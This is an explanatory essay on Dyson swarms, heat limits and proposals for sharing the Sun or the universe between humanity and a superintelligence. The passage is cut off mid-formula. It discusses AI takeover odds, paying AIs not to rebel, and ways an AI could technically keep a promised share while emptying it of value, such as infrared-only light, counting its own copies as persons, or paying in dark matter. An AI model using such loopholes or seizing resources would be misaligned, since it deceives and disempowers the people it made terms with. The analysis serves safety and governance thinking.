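# Measuring humanity's share of energy and matter alongside an expanding superintelligence

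## The Sun's output, Dyson swarms and the bargain in question

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. No such system exists yet, but people who expect one have asked what would happen to humanity if it expanded through the solar system, taking energy and matter for its own purposes. Some hope that it would leave humans a share, such as a small part of the Sun's output or of the galaxies its spacecraft could reach. The AI might do so out of goodwill or because an agreement bound it. Even a very small part of these resources would exceed everything humanity uses now. Sceptics answer that the AI would still have to give something up, and that the small size of the share is not in itself a reason to do so.

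The dispute depends partly on what such an AI would want. It also depends on the physical questions of how much energy there is to divide, how fast anyone could capture it, and whether humans could tell that they were getting what the AI had promised.

### The scale of the Sun's output

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, known as the solar luminosity. The light leaves in all directions, and Earth, 150 million kilometres away, catches about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of it. Above the atmosphere, each square metre facing the Sun receives about 1,361 watts. Human societies use about 2 × 10^13 watts from fuel, reactors, dams and solar panels combined.

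| | Power in watts | Multiple of the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use | 2 × 10^13 | |
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10^17 | about 8,500 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | about 2.2 billion |

A civilisation that used all the sunlight reaching Earth would consume thousands of times as much energy as humans do today, but more than 99.9999999 percent of the Sun's light would still pass into space.

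### What Dyson proposed

The idea of catching the rest goes back in the scientific literature to 1960, when the physicist Freeman Dyson, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, suggested a new way to look for extraterrestrials. He reasoned that matter and energy limit how far a technical species can grow, and he used our solar system as the model. Growth of 1 percent a year would multiply population and industry by a factor of 10^12 in about 3,000 years, a short time by the standards of stars. His example of building material was Jupiter. Taking apart a planet of that size would require about 10^37 joules, as much as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Jupiter's mass, spread around the Sun at twice Earth's distance, would make a layer two to three metres thick, enough to live on and to hold the machinery for using the sunlight. Dyson argued only that others might already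 have done this and that astronomers could look for them; he did not predict that humans would do it.

Dyson meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits around the star". He explained this within months of his paper, in a reply to readers' letters that called a solid shell or ring "mechanically impossible". Wright (2020) quotes the reply in *Dyson Spheres*, a review of the subject. Many people still believe he proposed a solid shell, partly because his paper refers to a "spherical shell" and an "artificial biosphere which completely surrounds its parent star". According to *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008), a report on a search for Dyson spheres, critics had from the start attacked a rigid hollow sphere that Dyson never meant. In an interview recorded in 1998, Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, he traced the rigid version to science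 fiction writers who had picked up the phrase "artificial biosphere". He added that he did not altogether approve of the name "Dyson sphere" but was stuck with it.

A rigid shell would fail for two reasons. A uniform hollow sphere and a star inside it exert no net gravitational force on each other, wherever the star sits. Nothing therefore holds the shell in place, as Wright explains, and after a small push it would drift into the star unless engines kept correcting its position. The shell would also collapse under its own weight. Sandberg's *Dyson Sphere FAQ* reproduces a calculation that treats the shell as two hemispheres, which the star's gravity presses together along a seam. For iron at Earth's distance from the Sun, the pressure at the seam is about 3.5 × 10^12 pascals, well over a thousand times what strong steel can bear.

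A Dyson swarm avoids both problems. It consists of a very large number of separate collectors, each in free fall on its own orbit, so none has to support another's weight. The swarm can also be used before it is finished. The first collector delivers power as soon as it reaches its orbit, and that power can help make the next one.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) later used this property in a worked design in *Eternity in six hours*, to examine whether a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach. They concluded that about six hours of the Sun's output would power the launches. Their design would collect that energy with a swarm, built by dismantling Mercury for material.

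Armstrong and Sandberg's finished swarm sits at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, where a complete sphere would have an area of 4.21 × 10^22 square metres. Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10^23 kilograms, mostly metal. If half of that became reflecting surface, it would provide 3.92 kilograms for each square metre of the sphere, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They call this ample, since they expect the mirrors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of stiffer struts. The mirrors concentrate sunlight on focal points, where heat engines, perhaps with solar cells, turn it into useful work.

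The obstacle is Mercury's gravity, since pulling the whole planet apart takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules. The Sun radiates that much in about 80 minutes, but a builder without a swarm cannot capture the Sun's whole output. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface, and the project generates its own power.

In the first round of the loop, one square kilometre of panels receives about 9 gigawatts in full sunlight, since sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square metre. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of this becomes usable power, and that a tenth of the usable power goes into throwing material off the planet with electromagnetic launchers. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and refining, or is lost. Lifting one kilogram to escape velocity takes about 9 megajoules, so in continuous sunlight the panels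 could lift about 33 kilograms a second, or roughly a million tonnes a year. They also assume that half of this material is fit for making collectors. At 3.92 kilograms per square metre, that half yields more than a hundred square kilometres of new collector for each year that the first square kilometre works.

Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years to process the material and place it in orbit. The new collectors then start working and beam their power back to Mercury to lift more material. In their model, the available power rises at first in five-year steps, which gradually smooth out into steady exponential growth. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years. If the five years of processing start when material leaves the planet, the last collectors would start working about five years after Mercury is gone.

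The 85-day figure is an artefact of the model, and Armstrong and Sandberg do not rely on it. They describe their method as exploratory engineering, which asks what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly achieve. They make two broad assumptions about technology: humans will eventually be able to do deliberately whatever nature does, and machines will be able to do any task that anyone can, including building more machines. They also acknowledge that their detailed assumptions are rough. Placing collectors gets harder as the orbits fill up. Mercury's core holds more iron than its crust, so early mining would waste more material, and engineers would need a way to cool the core as they worked. The planet might also lack some element that the machinery needs in bulk. They think these problems matter little, because exponential growth would make up for a slow start in a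 few more rounds.

That defence works better for errors in the efficiencies than for an error in the five-year processing time. Armstrong and Sandberg use the same processing time for the first shipload as for the last and largest, when the factories would be handling a large part of a planet at once. If processing took fifty years instead, the same loop would need two centuries or more. The case for decades therefore assumes that automated factories multiply as fast as the work does. The paper makes this assumption plausible, but no one has tested it on anything like this scale.

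Armstrong and Sandberg imagined a future humanity building the swarm, but their arithmetic doesn't depend on who runs the machines. A superintelligence that could automate mining and manufacture would have the same planet to mine and the same Sun to draw on. It would end up with about 1.3 × 10^26 watts of useful power, a third of the Sun's output. Earth lies outside the swarm, so it would go dark unless the builder left a gap for sunlight to reach it.

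### Why large energy use leaves Earth

An AI might seem to have an easier course, which is to stay on Earth and generate its power there, for instance by nuclear fusion. Waste heat rules this out beyond a certain size. Energy that runs a motor, smelts ore or switches the transistors in a chip ends up as heat, and a planet surrounded by vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. The power that a surface radiates follows the Stefan–Boltzmann law,

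P = σAT⁴,

where A is the area, T the absolute temperature and σ a constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. With the area fixed, more power means a higher temperature. For small additions the temperature rises by a quarter of the percentage by which the power rises.

Earth reflects about 30 percent of its sunlight, absorbs the remaining 1.2 × 10^17 watts and radiates the same amount back to space. Human energy use is now less than 0.02 percent of that, so its heat warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree at most. Greenhouse gases have a far larger effect because they trap heat. Sixty times present energy use would add about 0.7 degrees. Adding as much heat as Earth absorbs from sunlight would raise the average surface temperature from about 15 to about 70 degrees Celsius, even if nothing else in the climate changed. If someone released 1 percent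 of the Sun's output on Earth, the surface would have to reach about 19,000 kelvin to radiate it away, more than three times the temperature of the Sun's surface.

Better power stations do not help, because the limit is on heat, whatever the energy source. Even with cheap fusion, Sandberg points out, a large enough user would eventually need a cooling system much like a Dyson sphere. Shedding that heat takes area, and a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun has some 80 million times the surface area of Earth. A swarm there would still have to shed its heat as infrared radiation, which Dyson wanted astronomers to look for.

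Spacecraft designers already face this limit. Cooling one megawatt of computing in orbit takes about 13,000 square feet (1,200 square metres) of radiator panel, according to a figure quoted in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026). On 1 October 2026 Google launched a test satellite with four of its AI chips, about the computing power of one server. The chips run for about 15 minutes and then shut down to cool, according to *Could AI data centers run in space?* (Scripps News). On 25 November the US Federal Communications Commission approved a SpaceX plan for up to a million solar-powered data-centre satellites, according to *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (L.A. Times, 2026). *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Live Trading News, 2026) describes the plan as "almost entirely unbuilt" and gives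 an average of 175 kilowatts per satellite. At that average, the whole fleet would run on 175 gigawatts, about one part in 2 × 10^15 of the Sun's output.

### Outcome terms, floors and fractions

Suppose that an AI could build a full swarm and had promised humans a share. The promise could be an outcome term, which specifies a measurable result, here an amount of energy or matter, but not how the AI reasons. An example is "The sunlight reaching Earth, averaged over a year, will not fall below its present level." "The AI will care about human welfare" is not an outcome term, because humans could not verify it by measuring what they receive. Humans can check an outcome term without reading the AI's motives, but the check shows only whether the AI has kept its promise so far.

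An outcome term can set a floor, which guarantees a fixed amount whatever the other party acquires. Guaranteeing Earth's present sunlight would set a floor of 1.7 × 10^17 watts, whether the AI captures a hundredth of the Sun's output, all of it, or the output of every nearby star.

An outcome term can instead guarantee a fixed fraction of some total, so that the amount changes with the total. The parties have to specify this total, the denominator, because a billionth of the Sun's output is very different from a billionth of the reachable galaxies. Under a promise of one billionth of all the starlight the AI captures, humans would receive 3.8 × 10^15 watts while its swarm intercepts 1 percent of the Sun's light, far less than the sunlight Earth gets today. Once the swarm is complete, they would receive 3.8 × 10^17 watts, about twice Earth's sunlight. If the AI goes on to enclose a thousand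 stars like the Sun, they would be owed 3.8 × 10^20 watts.

Humans could check the floor with a light meter above the atmosphere, without knowing what the AI was doing anywhere else. To check the fraction, they would also need to know how much the AI holds, because the meter measures only the light they receive. A reading of 3.8 × 10^17 watts would meet the agreed fraction if the AI held one star, but would be only a thousandth of the amount required if it held a thousand.

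## Who has proposed what share, and who would give it

Proposals to share out the Sun or the universe differ in who gives and who receives, though people often discuss them as one idea. In some, an AI leaves humans a share or agrees to split everything with them. In others, humans are still in control and either pay AIs to cooperate or divide space among themselves. The first kind can fail if the superintelligence breaks its word, and the second if humans can't agree among themselves or lose control.

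### One galaxy as a reserve

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a reserve for humans in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on how to choose the criteria for an AI's goals. He was considering a superintelligence whose builders had told it to do whatever is morally right. If the right thing to do is to produce the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain, the AI might convert all the matter within its reach into "hedonium", matter organised to generate as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are unlikely to be the most efficient way of doing that, so everyone would probably die.

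Bostrom's alternative was to let the AI convert everything except the Milky Way. He counted about a hundred billion other galaxies, so the moral project would lose only a tiny fraction of the total. Humans and other animals would have a whole galaxy, in which civilisations could last for billions of years. He was inclined to prefer this outcome, though he admitted that this meant not always putting morality first.

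Humanity itself would grant this share. Nobody would bargain with the AI, because its builders would write the reserve into its goals. The reserve's safety therefore depends on their ability to give an AI the goals they intend. The reserve is also a floor, so humans would get the same galaxy whether the number within reach is Bostrom's figure or Armstrong and Sandberg's much lower one of about 4 billion. Bostrom was illustrating how much weight a person might give to morality, and he did not work out how humans would divide the galaxy or what would keep the AI out of it.

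### Half the universe for an honourable AI

Another plan relies on a promise from the AI. Humans would make or find an AI that is about as capable as a person, could quickly improve itself enough to take over the world, and keeps its promises even in extreme situations. They would offer to let it act freely and improve itself. In return, it would promise to destroy every other attempt to build general AI for 1,000 years, while disturbing human life as little as possible. After that, it would divide the universe into two halves with roughly equal resources and leave for one of them with its kind. Preferably, the halves would never affect each other again. An AI that refused could go on living in its closed environment for a time, but humans would pause that environment before the AI became able to break out.

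The plan requires an AI that never lies and can bind its own future conduct, but the AI need not share human values. Such an AI cannot accept the offer while intending to cheat, so if it prefers half the universe to confinement, its best course is to commit to keeping the deal and then accept. A dishonest AI would also accept, so humans cannot tell from the answer whether the AI is honest. They have to find out before making the offer, while the AI is still no more capable than they are.

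No one knows how to build an honourable AI or recognise one. The plan's proponent guesses that at least one in ten billion human-level minds, drawn from evolved species in general, would be honourable enough, and considers this far more likely than finding a mind that happens to have human values. At that rate, even a test that wrongly passed only one dishonest mind in a million would pass about 10,000 dishonest minds for every honourable one. Developers would need a way of making AIs that produced honourable ones far more often than one in ten billion.

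Another problem is that the AI makes its promise in captivity. Someone who kept every promise, however it was obtained, would be an easy target for kidnappers, so a sensible AI might honour only terms it considers fair. The proponent thinks the offer is fair, and that even a renegotiated deal would leave humanity a decent part of the universe.

The plan does not specify whether "roughly equal resources" means mass, usable energy or numbers of galaxies, or who would draw the boundary. Humans could check their half only by measuring the whole. By then the AI would have been superior for 1,000 years, and humans would have no way to enforce the split. The proponent would prefer that humanity ban general AI for a very long time.

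### Paying AIs while humans are in control

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes the reverse case, in which humans hold the resources and give AIs some of them in return for not rebelling. Its example is an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and which has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe if it tries. If the AI is risk-neutral, meaning that it values every additional unit of resources equally, that chance is worth as much to it as half the universe for certain. Humans would have to offer it more than half, and the AI might reasonably doubt that they would ever hand it over.

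The proposed remedy is to train AIs so that additional resources matter less to them the more they have. The suggested utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly more wealth loses its value. With α at 0.01, the paper's main example, an AI with $1,000 already has more than 99.99 percent of the utility it would get from owning the universe.

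Let q be the chance that a rebellion succeeds and p the chance, in the AI's estimate, that humans pay what they promised. If failure and non-payment both leave the AI with nothing, it does better by cooperating when p(1 − e^(−αx)) is greater than q, where x is the payment. Solving for x gives

x > −(1/α) ln(1 − q/p).

With q at 50 percent and p at 51 percent, the payment is about $394. For an AI that discounts future payments by 10 percent a year, that is worth the same as about 10 cents a day. The same formula gives the payment for other levels of trust, rounded up to the next dollar. The last column gives the share of the universe that a risk-neutral AI would want humans to exceed.

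| Chance of being paid, in the AI's estimate | Risk-averse AI | Risk-neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $70 | 50% |
| 90% | $82 | 56% |
| 60% | $180 | 83% |
| 51% | $394 | 98% |
| 50% or less | no payment is enough | no payment is enough |

The sums stay affordable even if training makes the AI much less risk-averse than planned. With α at one millionth, the payment rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which could still be less than a superintelligence's daily work is worth. An AI that is too risk-averse would rather steal $10 with near certainty than earn a larger but less certain wage. *Risk-Averse AIs* also recommends paying every running copy of an AI, since a copy may not care what the others receive. Paying a billion copies 10 cents a day each would cost about $36 billion a year.

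The scheme stops working in the bottom row of the table, because an AI that is nearly certain of winning cannot be more certain of being paid. *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges that no deal is possible in that case. It proposes paying earlier, weaker systems, which might reveal that their goals differ from what their developers intended, or help make later systems safe. The 10 cents a day is therefore the price of an AI's cooperation while humans could still stop it, not what a superintelligence that had already taken over would give up by sparing humanity.

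### Dividing space among people

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) assumes that humans keep control and discusses what they should do with the universe. AI Futures Project is a forecasting group, but it presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and the AIs that follow help human governments plan the settlement of space. The plan for dividing galaxies appears in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team took this material out of the main text because they feared policymakers in Washington would find galaxy auctions too strange.

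Everyone receives a claim to part of space. A reader commenting on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the group's announcement of the scenario, puts the expected size of each claim at a ten-billionth of everything within reach. If 4 billion galaxies are within reach, that is about two-fifths of a galaxy. Holders can sell their claims for assets on Earth. The supplement mentions a possible waiting period before anyone can sell, though it describes even this as somewhat paternalistic. It says space could also be distributed in stages, with 10 percent at the start, another 10 percent after a century, another 10 percent after a millennium and so on. After a thousand years, 70 percent would still be unallocated. The epilogue mentions another scheme to give 10 percent of resources to people who had behaved altruistically.

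Settlers could run their territory as they liked, within universal rules against slavery and torture. According to the supplement, finding the exact limits of these rules might take "non-trivial reflection by advanced ASI" (artificial superintelligence). A commenter asked why AIs that could do this shouldn't settle the rest of moral philosophy before anyone signs a treaty dividing the universe. A co-author of the scenario replied that relying on the AIs in this way was basically right, and that the team had wanted to give a concrete picture of where it might lead. The co-author also conceded that making AIs this good at philosophy could be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

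The supplement suggests in passing that every colonising probe might have to carry an AI warden to stop colonists from seizing space that belongs to other people. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea but leaves open how people would decide what the wardens should forbid.

The wardens would enforce a division that humans had agreed on, and the AIs would give nothing of their own. The scheme therefore assumes that superintelligent AIs will keep respecting human property. In his essay *On Owning Galaxies* (2026), Simon Lermen rejects this assumption and attributes the belief that people will own galaxies to a "huge lack of imagination". If he is right, a claim to a galaxy would protect its holder no better than shares in a company would.

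### Selling a galaxy

Even if property rights survive, tradable claims could make present inequality permanent. People who are rich when the division takes place could buy the claims of people who need money, and the supply of galaxies is fixed. According to the epilogue, the wealthy would end up controlling far more space than others, but this would be tolerable because even the poorest would be rich by 2026 standards.

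A rough calculation suggests how much people could buy this way. The reachable universe contains about 20 billion times as much ordinary matter as the Milky Way, counting gas as well as stars. Suppose all of it sold for as much as everything people own today, about $500 trillion. A Milky Way's worth of matter would then cost $25,000. A person with average wealth, about $60,000, could afford two, and a billionaire could afford 40,000.

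Critics of the epilogue argue that this inequality would be worse than having a smaller house than one's neighbour. People soon have all the luxury they can use, but they might always have a use for more years of life. Energy and matter ultimately limit how long a mind can run, so someone with a thousand galaxies could live roughly a thousand times as long as someone with one. A permanent division would also reward reckless behaviour beforehand, since every gain made before the cut-off would last for ever. The supplement warns that people who expect bargaining power to decide the division will compete for position when they should be cooperating on safety. The critics reply that tradable claims create this incentive, because people can use money earned before the division to buy galaxies after it.

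Their main remedy is to make the shares inalienable, so that no one could sell a share, pledge it as security for a loan or lease it for a thousand years. Many countries already forbid people to sell their organs, and Americans cannot assign their Social Security benefits to someone else. Free sale went badly in Russia after the Soviet Union, where citizens received shares in state companies, many sold them cheaply, and a few people gained control within a decade.

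A drawback of inalienable shares is that a person who cares nothing for a distant galaxy could not exchange it for something useful now. Supporters answer that societies already forbid people from making some voluntary sales, such as selling themselves into slavery, and that most owners would find a use for their territory, if only by having machines mine it and send the output home.

It is uncertain how many people would sell. The reader who estimated the size of the claims doubts that there would be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority, since everyone would receive such a valuable asset at once. Some people might also keep their claims for religious reasons. These obstacles would slow the concentration of ownership but not remove its cause, because claims could be sold at any time and a buyer who never dies could keep them forever.

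A second remedy would leave most of space unallocated. Humanity could assign everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further shell, also 1,000 light-years thick, to a future competition or civic process. This resembles the supplement's stages, except that later generations would also choose the method of allocation. People could cheat by copying themselves to gain more votes or entries. Counting all the copies as one person might prevent this, but it would not stop someone from raising many loyal descendants. Mistakes in an early round would affect only that round, while mistakes in a single permanent division could not be corrected.

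### Whether a small allotment would be enough

All these schemes are meant to give humanity a large share, or at least a galaxy. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on where present AI development is likely to lead, predicts that humanity will survive and live well on a tiny share, while AIs take nearly everything else and never give it back.

Survival on these terms requires AIs to care about humans a little. The essay compares these AIs to people who discover a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would not let it die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources, and AIs trained on human writing might acquire a similar attitude. The essay also predicts that such AIs would treat humans well. Farm animals suffer because people want something from them, but a mature superintelligence would have no use for human labour or bodies, so humans could live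 as well as their allotment allowed.

The loss would show later, because a given amount of matter supports only so much computation, and people who wanted to grow into minds as powerful as the leading AIs would never have the means. Long after the stars have burned out, a civilisation with a small store of matter and energy would have to shrink or stop. The essay therefore argues against haste, because if humanity waited, perhaps for a thousand years, it might build a superintelligence that left it far more. Waiting would take away the chance of greatly extended lives for people alive today, and other disasters might strike in the meantime. On those disasters, the essay argues that humans would cause nearly all the ones that threaten extinction on this timescale, and that a civilisation able to enforce a long pause on AI could probably prevent those too.

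Past agreements make a thousand-year pause look doubtful. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the Iran nuclear agreement barely two years. *AI 2040* plans to finish its work within a decade or two, both for this reason and because a country could secretly train an AI on hidden chips.

Readers of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* questioned whether its middle outcome is stable. One argued that humanity would die out if AIs valued humans slightly less, and would have a real say in what happened if they valued humans slightly more. Another feared that a superintelligence acting in haste might turn the living world into computers before it protected anyone. The author agreed that a sufficiently stingy AI could let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and stored records, which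 would preserve what the essay calls "the future of humanity". To rule this out, a promise of a share to "humanity" would have to name living people among its recipients.

People who agree on the forecast can still disagree about whether the outcome is good. If extra resources matter less the more people have, one galaxy, or even one planet with its sunlight, provides most of what humans could want. Someone with this view would be satisfied with a high enough minimum amount, which is how Bostrom could be content with a reserve of one galaxy. But if each additional galaxy allows as many good lives as the last, a civilisation with one galaxy out of 4 billion has lost almost everything of value, so someone with this view would insist on a large fraction.

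### Existing treaty language

None of these proposals contains a drafted treaty clause giving humans a share. The closest existing language concerns sharing between countries. According to the Prindle Institute (2024), the Outer Space Treaty bans the appropriation of outer space and requires countries to explore and use it for the benefit of all. The later Moon Treaty calls the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind" and provides for an international regime to ensure an "equitable sharing" of the benefits. No major spacefaring nation has ratified the Moon Treaty, and the first Trump administration said that the United States does not regard outer space as a global commons.

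Governments wrote both treaties for states, so neither provides for an AI as a party. The term "equitable sharing" does not specify a minimum or a fraction.

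## What a fraction of the Sun or the universe could mean

Parties to a treaty that named a figure, such as 1 percent of the Sun, could still disagree about what it meant. The figure could refer to the Sun's light or to its matter. A share of the light could mean the light collected or only the light put to use, and people with a right to collect light may not own any equipment to collect it with. The amount that 1 percent represents can vary by a factor of tens of thousands, depending on which meaning the parties choose.

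### A tradable claim to sunlight

The LessWrong post *Splitting the Sun Equally* (2026) works out how each person might own part of the Sun. Its author had heard a podcast guest suggest that everyone have a legal right to the proceeds of a fraction of the Sun. The author thinks this was "probably" the philosopher Will MacAskill, on the Win-Win podcast of 27 January 2026, but the post doesn't quote the episode, so the attribution is unconfirmed. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that one country or company could seize the solar system's unclaimed resources and so turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance.

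The post describes a distant future in which spacecraft around the Sun power most of the economy and humans find it hard to earn a living. A state would pay everyone an income from sunlight, much as Alaska pays its residents from oil. Each person would own one nine-billionth of the Sun's output, about 4.2 × 10^16 watts. That is some 2,000 times what humanity uses today and a quarter of the sunlight that Earth intercepts. Collecting that much power at Earth's distance from the Sun would take about 31 million square kilometres of panels per person, slightly more than the area of Africa.

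Anyone whose panels collect more than their entitlement would have to rent the difference from others, while people who collect less would owe nothing. Each person would set a price for their slice in a central database, and the state would match each renter with the cheapest slice still on offer. In the post's example, a panel owner receives a bill for $283, due within 30 days, and the money goes to the owner of the slice.

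The rent would depend on how scarce sunlight had become. If collectors caught 1 percent of the Sun's light, they would need at most 90 million of the roughly 9 billion slices people owned. Owners would undercut one another until the price was close to zero, and they could expect a substantial income only when the swarm of collectors was nearly complete. The author worries most that charging for sunlight too early would hold back cheap solar power while nearly all the light still goes to waste, and that the plan might do most people more harm than good until space is far more developed. Competition between owners would limit that harm by keeping the price low.

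### Light caught and light used

The post applies the entitlement to a person's "total power collection", which could mean either the light that strikes the panels or the electricity they produce. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a swarm would turn a third of the light it caught into useful power. At that efficiency, an owner entitled to 4.2 × 10^16 watts of electricity could catch three times as much light before paying rent as an owner entitled to the same number of watts of light. Counting light would give every owner a reason to waste less, whereas counting electricity would favour inefficient collectors, which take light from other people and waste it.

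An AI that promised humans only a certain number of watts could keep its promise while nearly everything on Earth died, because the form of the energy matters too. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance that neither stored energy nor beamed it away would radiate its waste heat at about 630 kelvin. Earth, outside the swarm, would still receive roughly 1,361 watts per square metre, as it does today, but all of it would be infrared. The sky would be dark and plants could not grow. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay on whether an AI would leave a gap in its swarm, therefore describes the light passing through the gap as sunlight "not transformed to infrared".

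The parties could avoid this by specifying wavelengths, or by counting only the energy that can do work. An ideal heat engine that runs between a hot source and cooler surroundings can turn this fraction of the heat into work:

1 − T_cold/T_hot,

with both temperatures in kelvin. On Earth, where the surroundings are at about 288 kelvin, the limit is about 95 percent for heat at the temperature of the Sun's surface, 54 percent for heat from a source at 630 kelvin, and 4 percent for heat from a source at 300 kelvin. A joule from a lukewarm radiator is therefore worth far less than a joule of sunlight.

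### A right to collect or a supply of power

A person with a right to collect sunlight still needs a collector with a clear view of the Sun. If others build on closer orbits and catch 90 percent of the light, everything farther out receives, on average, a tenth of what it did before. Under the rental scheme, the outer owners would owe no rent for light they no longer caught, but most of their equipment would be useless. *Splitting the Sun Equally* recognises that such a society would need rules about who may use the inner orbits. It would also need heavy fees for blocking an inhabited planet's light, because the entitlement itself does not protect Earth. Without such rules, the owner of a complete inner swarm could pay all the rent due and still block Earth's sunlight.

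People who received a supply of power would not have to build anything, but they could not use much of it on Earth. If one person used a full slice here, Earth would have to shed an extra 4.2 × 10^16 watts of heat, about a third of what it now absorbs from sunlight, and its average surface temperature would rise by about 22 degrees Celsius. People would have to use nearly all of a large share in space. A reader of the post suggests that people assign their slices directly to projects they want to support, such as making Mars habitable or settling Alpha Centauri, instead of renting them out. The reader admits that this would lose many of the advantages of a market.

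Economists draw a similar distinction between receiving an income and owning the asset that produces it. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare plans for sharing wealth once AI can do all human work, and rank them by how much control citizens get over the machines. Cash payments give citizens the least control, followed by a state investment fund and then personal shareholdings. Citizens get the most control when each owns equipment with a switch that can shut it down or destroy it. The argument for control is that a government might stop paying people whose labour it no longer needs. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too pessimistic, since every developed country already supports many people who don't work.

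Whoever owns the solar collectors can cut off other people's power by redirecting a beam. Humans who owned their own collectors would lose power only if someone blocked the light or took the collectors. Ownership would give them some protection against a careless or grudging partner, but much less against a superintelligence that no longer respected property, which is what *On Owning Galaxies* predicts.

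Private deals could also weaken people's ownership. *Splitting the Sun Equally* raises the question of whether people should be free to choose who rents their slice. If they were, a solar company might require its employees to rent their slices to it at a discount. Employers could not demand this if owners could rent only to the next anonymous buyer.

### Counting people and counting stars

The size of an equal share also depends on who counts as a person. In the post's scenario, the law comes to recognise simulated brains as persons. One of them buys computing power, runs a million copies of itself, uses their slices to manipulate the market, and then archives all the copies but one. The copier would control a million slices, but in a population of 9 billion this would shrink everyone else's slice by about 0.01 percent, so few people would notice.

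This kind of copying would bring in far more power than it used. Even if each copy took a megawatt to run, about 50,000 times the power of a human brain, the slice that came with it would supply about 40 billion times that much. Copying would keep producing a surplus until a slice supplied only enough power to run one person, and by then the Sun would have nearly 4 × 10^20 owners.

In an agreement with a superintelligence, the same weakness could leave humans with almost nothing. If the AI's copies counted as persons, making 9 trillion of them would reduce humanity's combined share to about a thousandth of the Sun. At a megawatt each, the copies would use less than a ten-millionth of the Sun's output, and the AI would technically have kept a promise of equal shares. Giving humanity as a whole a single share would prevent this. So would closing the list of shareholders when the agreement was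 signed, though people born later would then own only what they inherited.

The parties must also decide whether humanity's share grows as the AI captures more power. Suppose the agreement gives humans 1 percent of the power the AI captures on the day of signing, when it has only Armstrong and Sandberg's first square kilometre of panels on Mercury. Those panels receive 9 gigawatts, so the agreement would guarantee humans a minimum of only 90 megawatts, the output of a small power station, even after the AI had surrounded the Sun.

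A share of the Sun, even a growing one, does not cover other stars. According to the post, dividing the Sun would leave the stars of Alpha Centauri unregulated and so draw activity there, which would be good because a humanity spread over several stars would be harder to wipe out. But an AI bound by the same terms could build its largest swarm around another star and owe humans no share of it.

### The Sun's light and the Sun's matter

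The Sun contains 2 × 10^30 kilograms of matter, equivalent to 1.8 × 10^47 joules by E = mc². Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimate that a star like the Sun radiates energy equivalent to 1.35 × 10^27 kilograms over its life, or 0.068 percent of its mass. That is about 1.2 × 10^44 joules, which the Sun would emit in 10 billion years at its present output. It has already emitted nearly half of this energy. A share of the Sun's future light is therefore a share of only about one three-thousandth of the energy equivalent of its mass.

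How much of the rest anyone could release is uncertain. Left alone, the Sun will fuse only the hydrogen in and around its core. Fusing all of its hydrogen would release about 0.5 percent of its mass as energy. Releasing much more would take something like a black hole surrounded by machinery that collects energy from infalling matter, and no one knows how to build that.

An AI might also want the matter to make computers. Computers can in principle run on very little power, so a superintelligence might value the Sun more as raw material than as a source of energy. Some people expect it to take the Sun apart within 10,000 years. Lifting that much matter out of the Sun's gravity would take about as much energy as the Sun radiates in tens of millions of years. The superintelligence would therefore need a much stronger source of power, perhaps fusion of the hydrogen it had already removed, and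 a way to shed the heat. No one has shown in detail how this could work.

If it is possible, a promise about the Sun's light would not protect the matter that produces it. If the AI removed two-thirds of the Sun's mass, the remainder would become a red dwarf, a small, dim star that could shine for a trillion years or so at 1 or 2 percent of the Sun's present luminosity. Humans with a right to 1 percent of the Sun's output would then receive 1 percent of that much smaller amount. They would receive nothing if the AI dismantled the whole Sun.

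A fraction of the universe is hard to define, first because the total depends on how fast probes can travel. According to Sandberg and colleagues, probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach 6.3 × 10^50 kilograms of matter, and probes at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach 2.3 × 10^52 kilograms, 36 times as much. About 85 percent of the larger figure is dark matter, which astronomers know only through its gravity, and another 14 percent is thin gas between the galaxies. Stars make up 0.8 percent. Because one percent of the reachable universe by mass is more than all its stars, an AI could give humanity that share entirely in dark matter and gas and keep every star.

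### A joule now and a joule later

Two parties with equal amounts of energy might still get very different use from it if one can wait. The argument concerns computing, which matters most to anyone who hopes to run minds for as long as the universe allows. A computer that erases a bit, resetting a memory cell whatever it held before, must release some heat. Landauer's limit gives the minimum:

E = kT ln 2,

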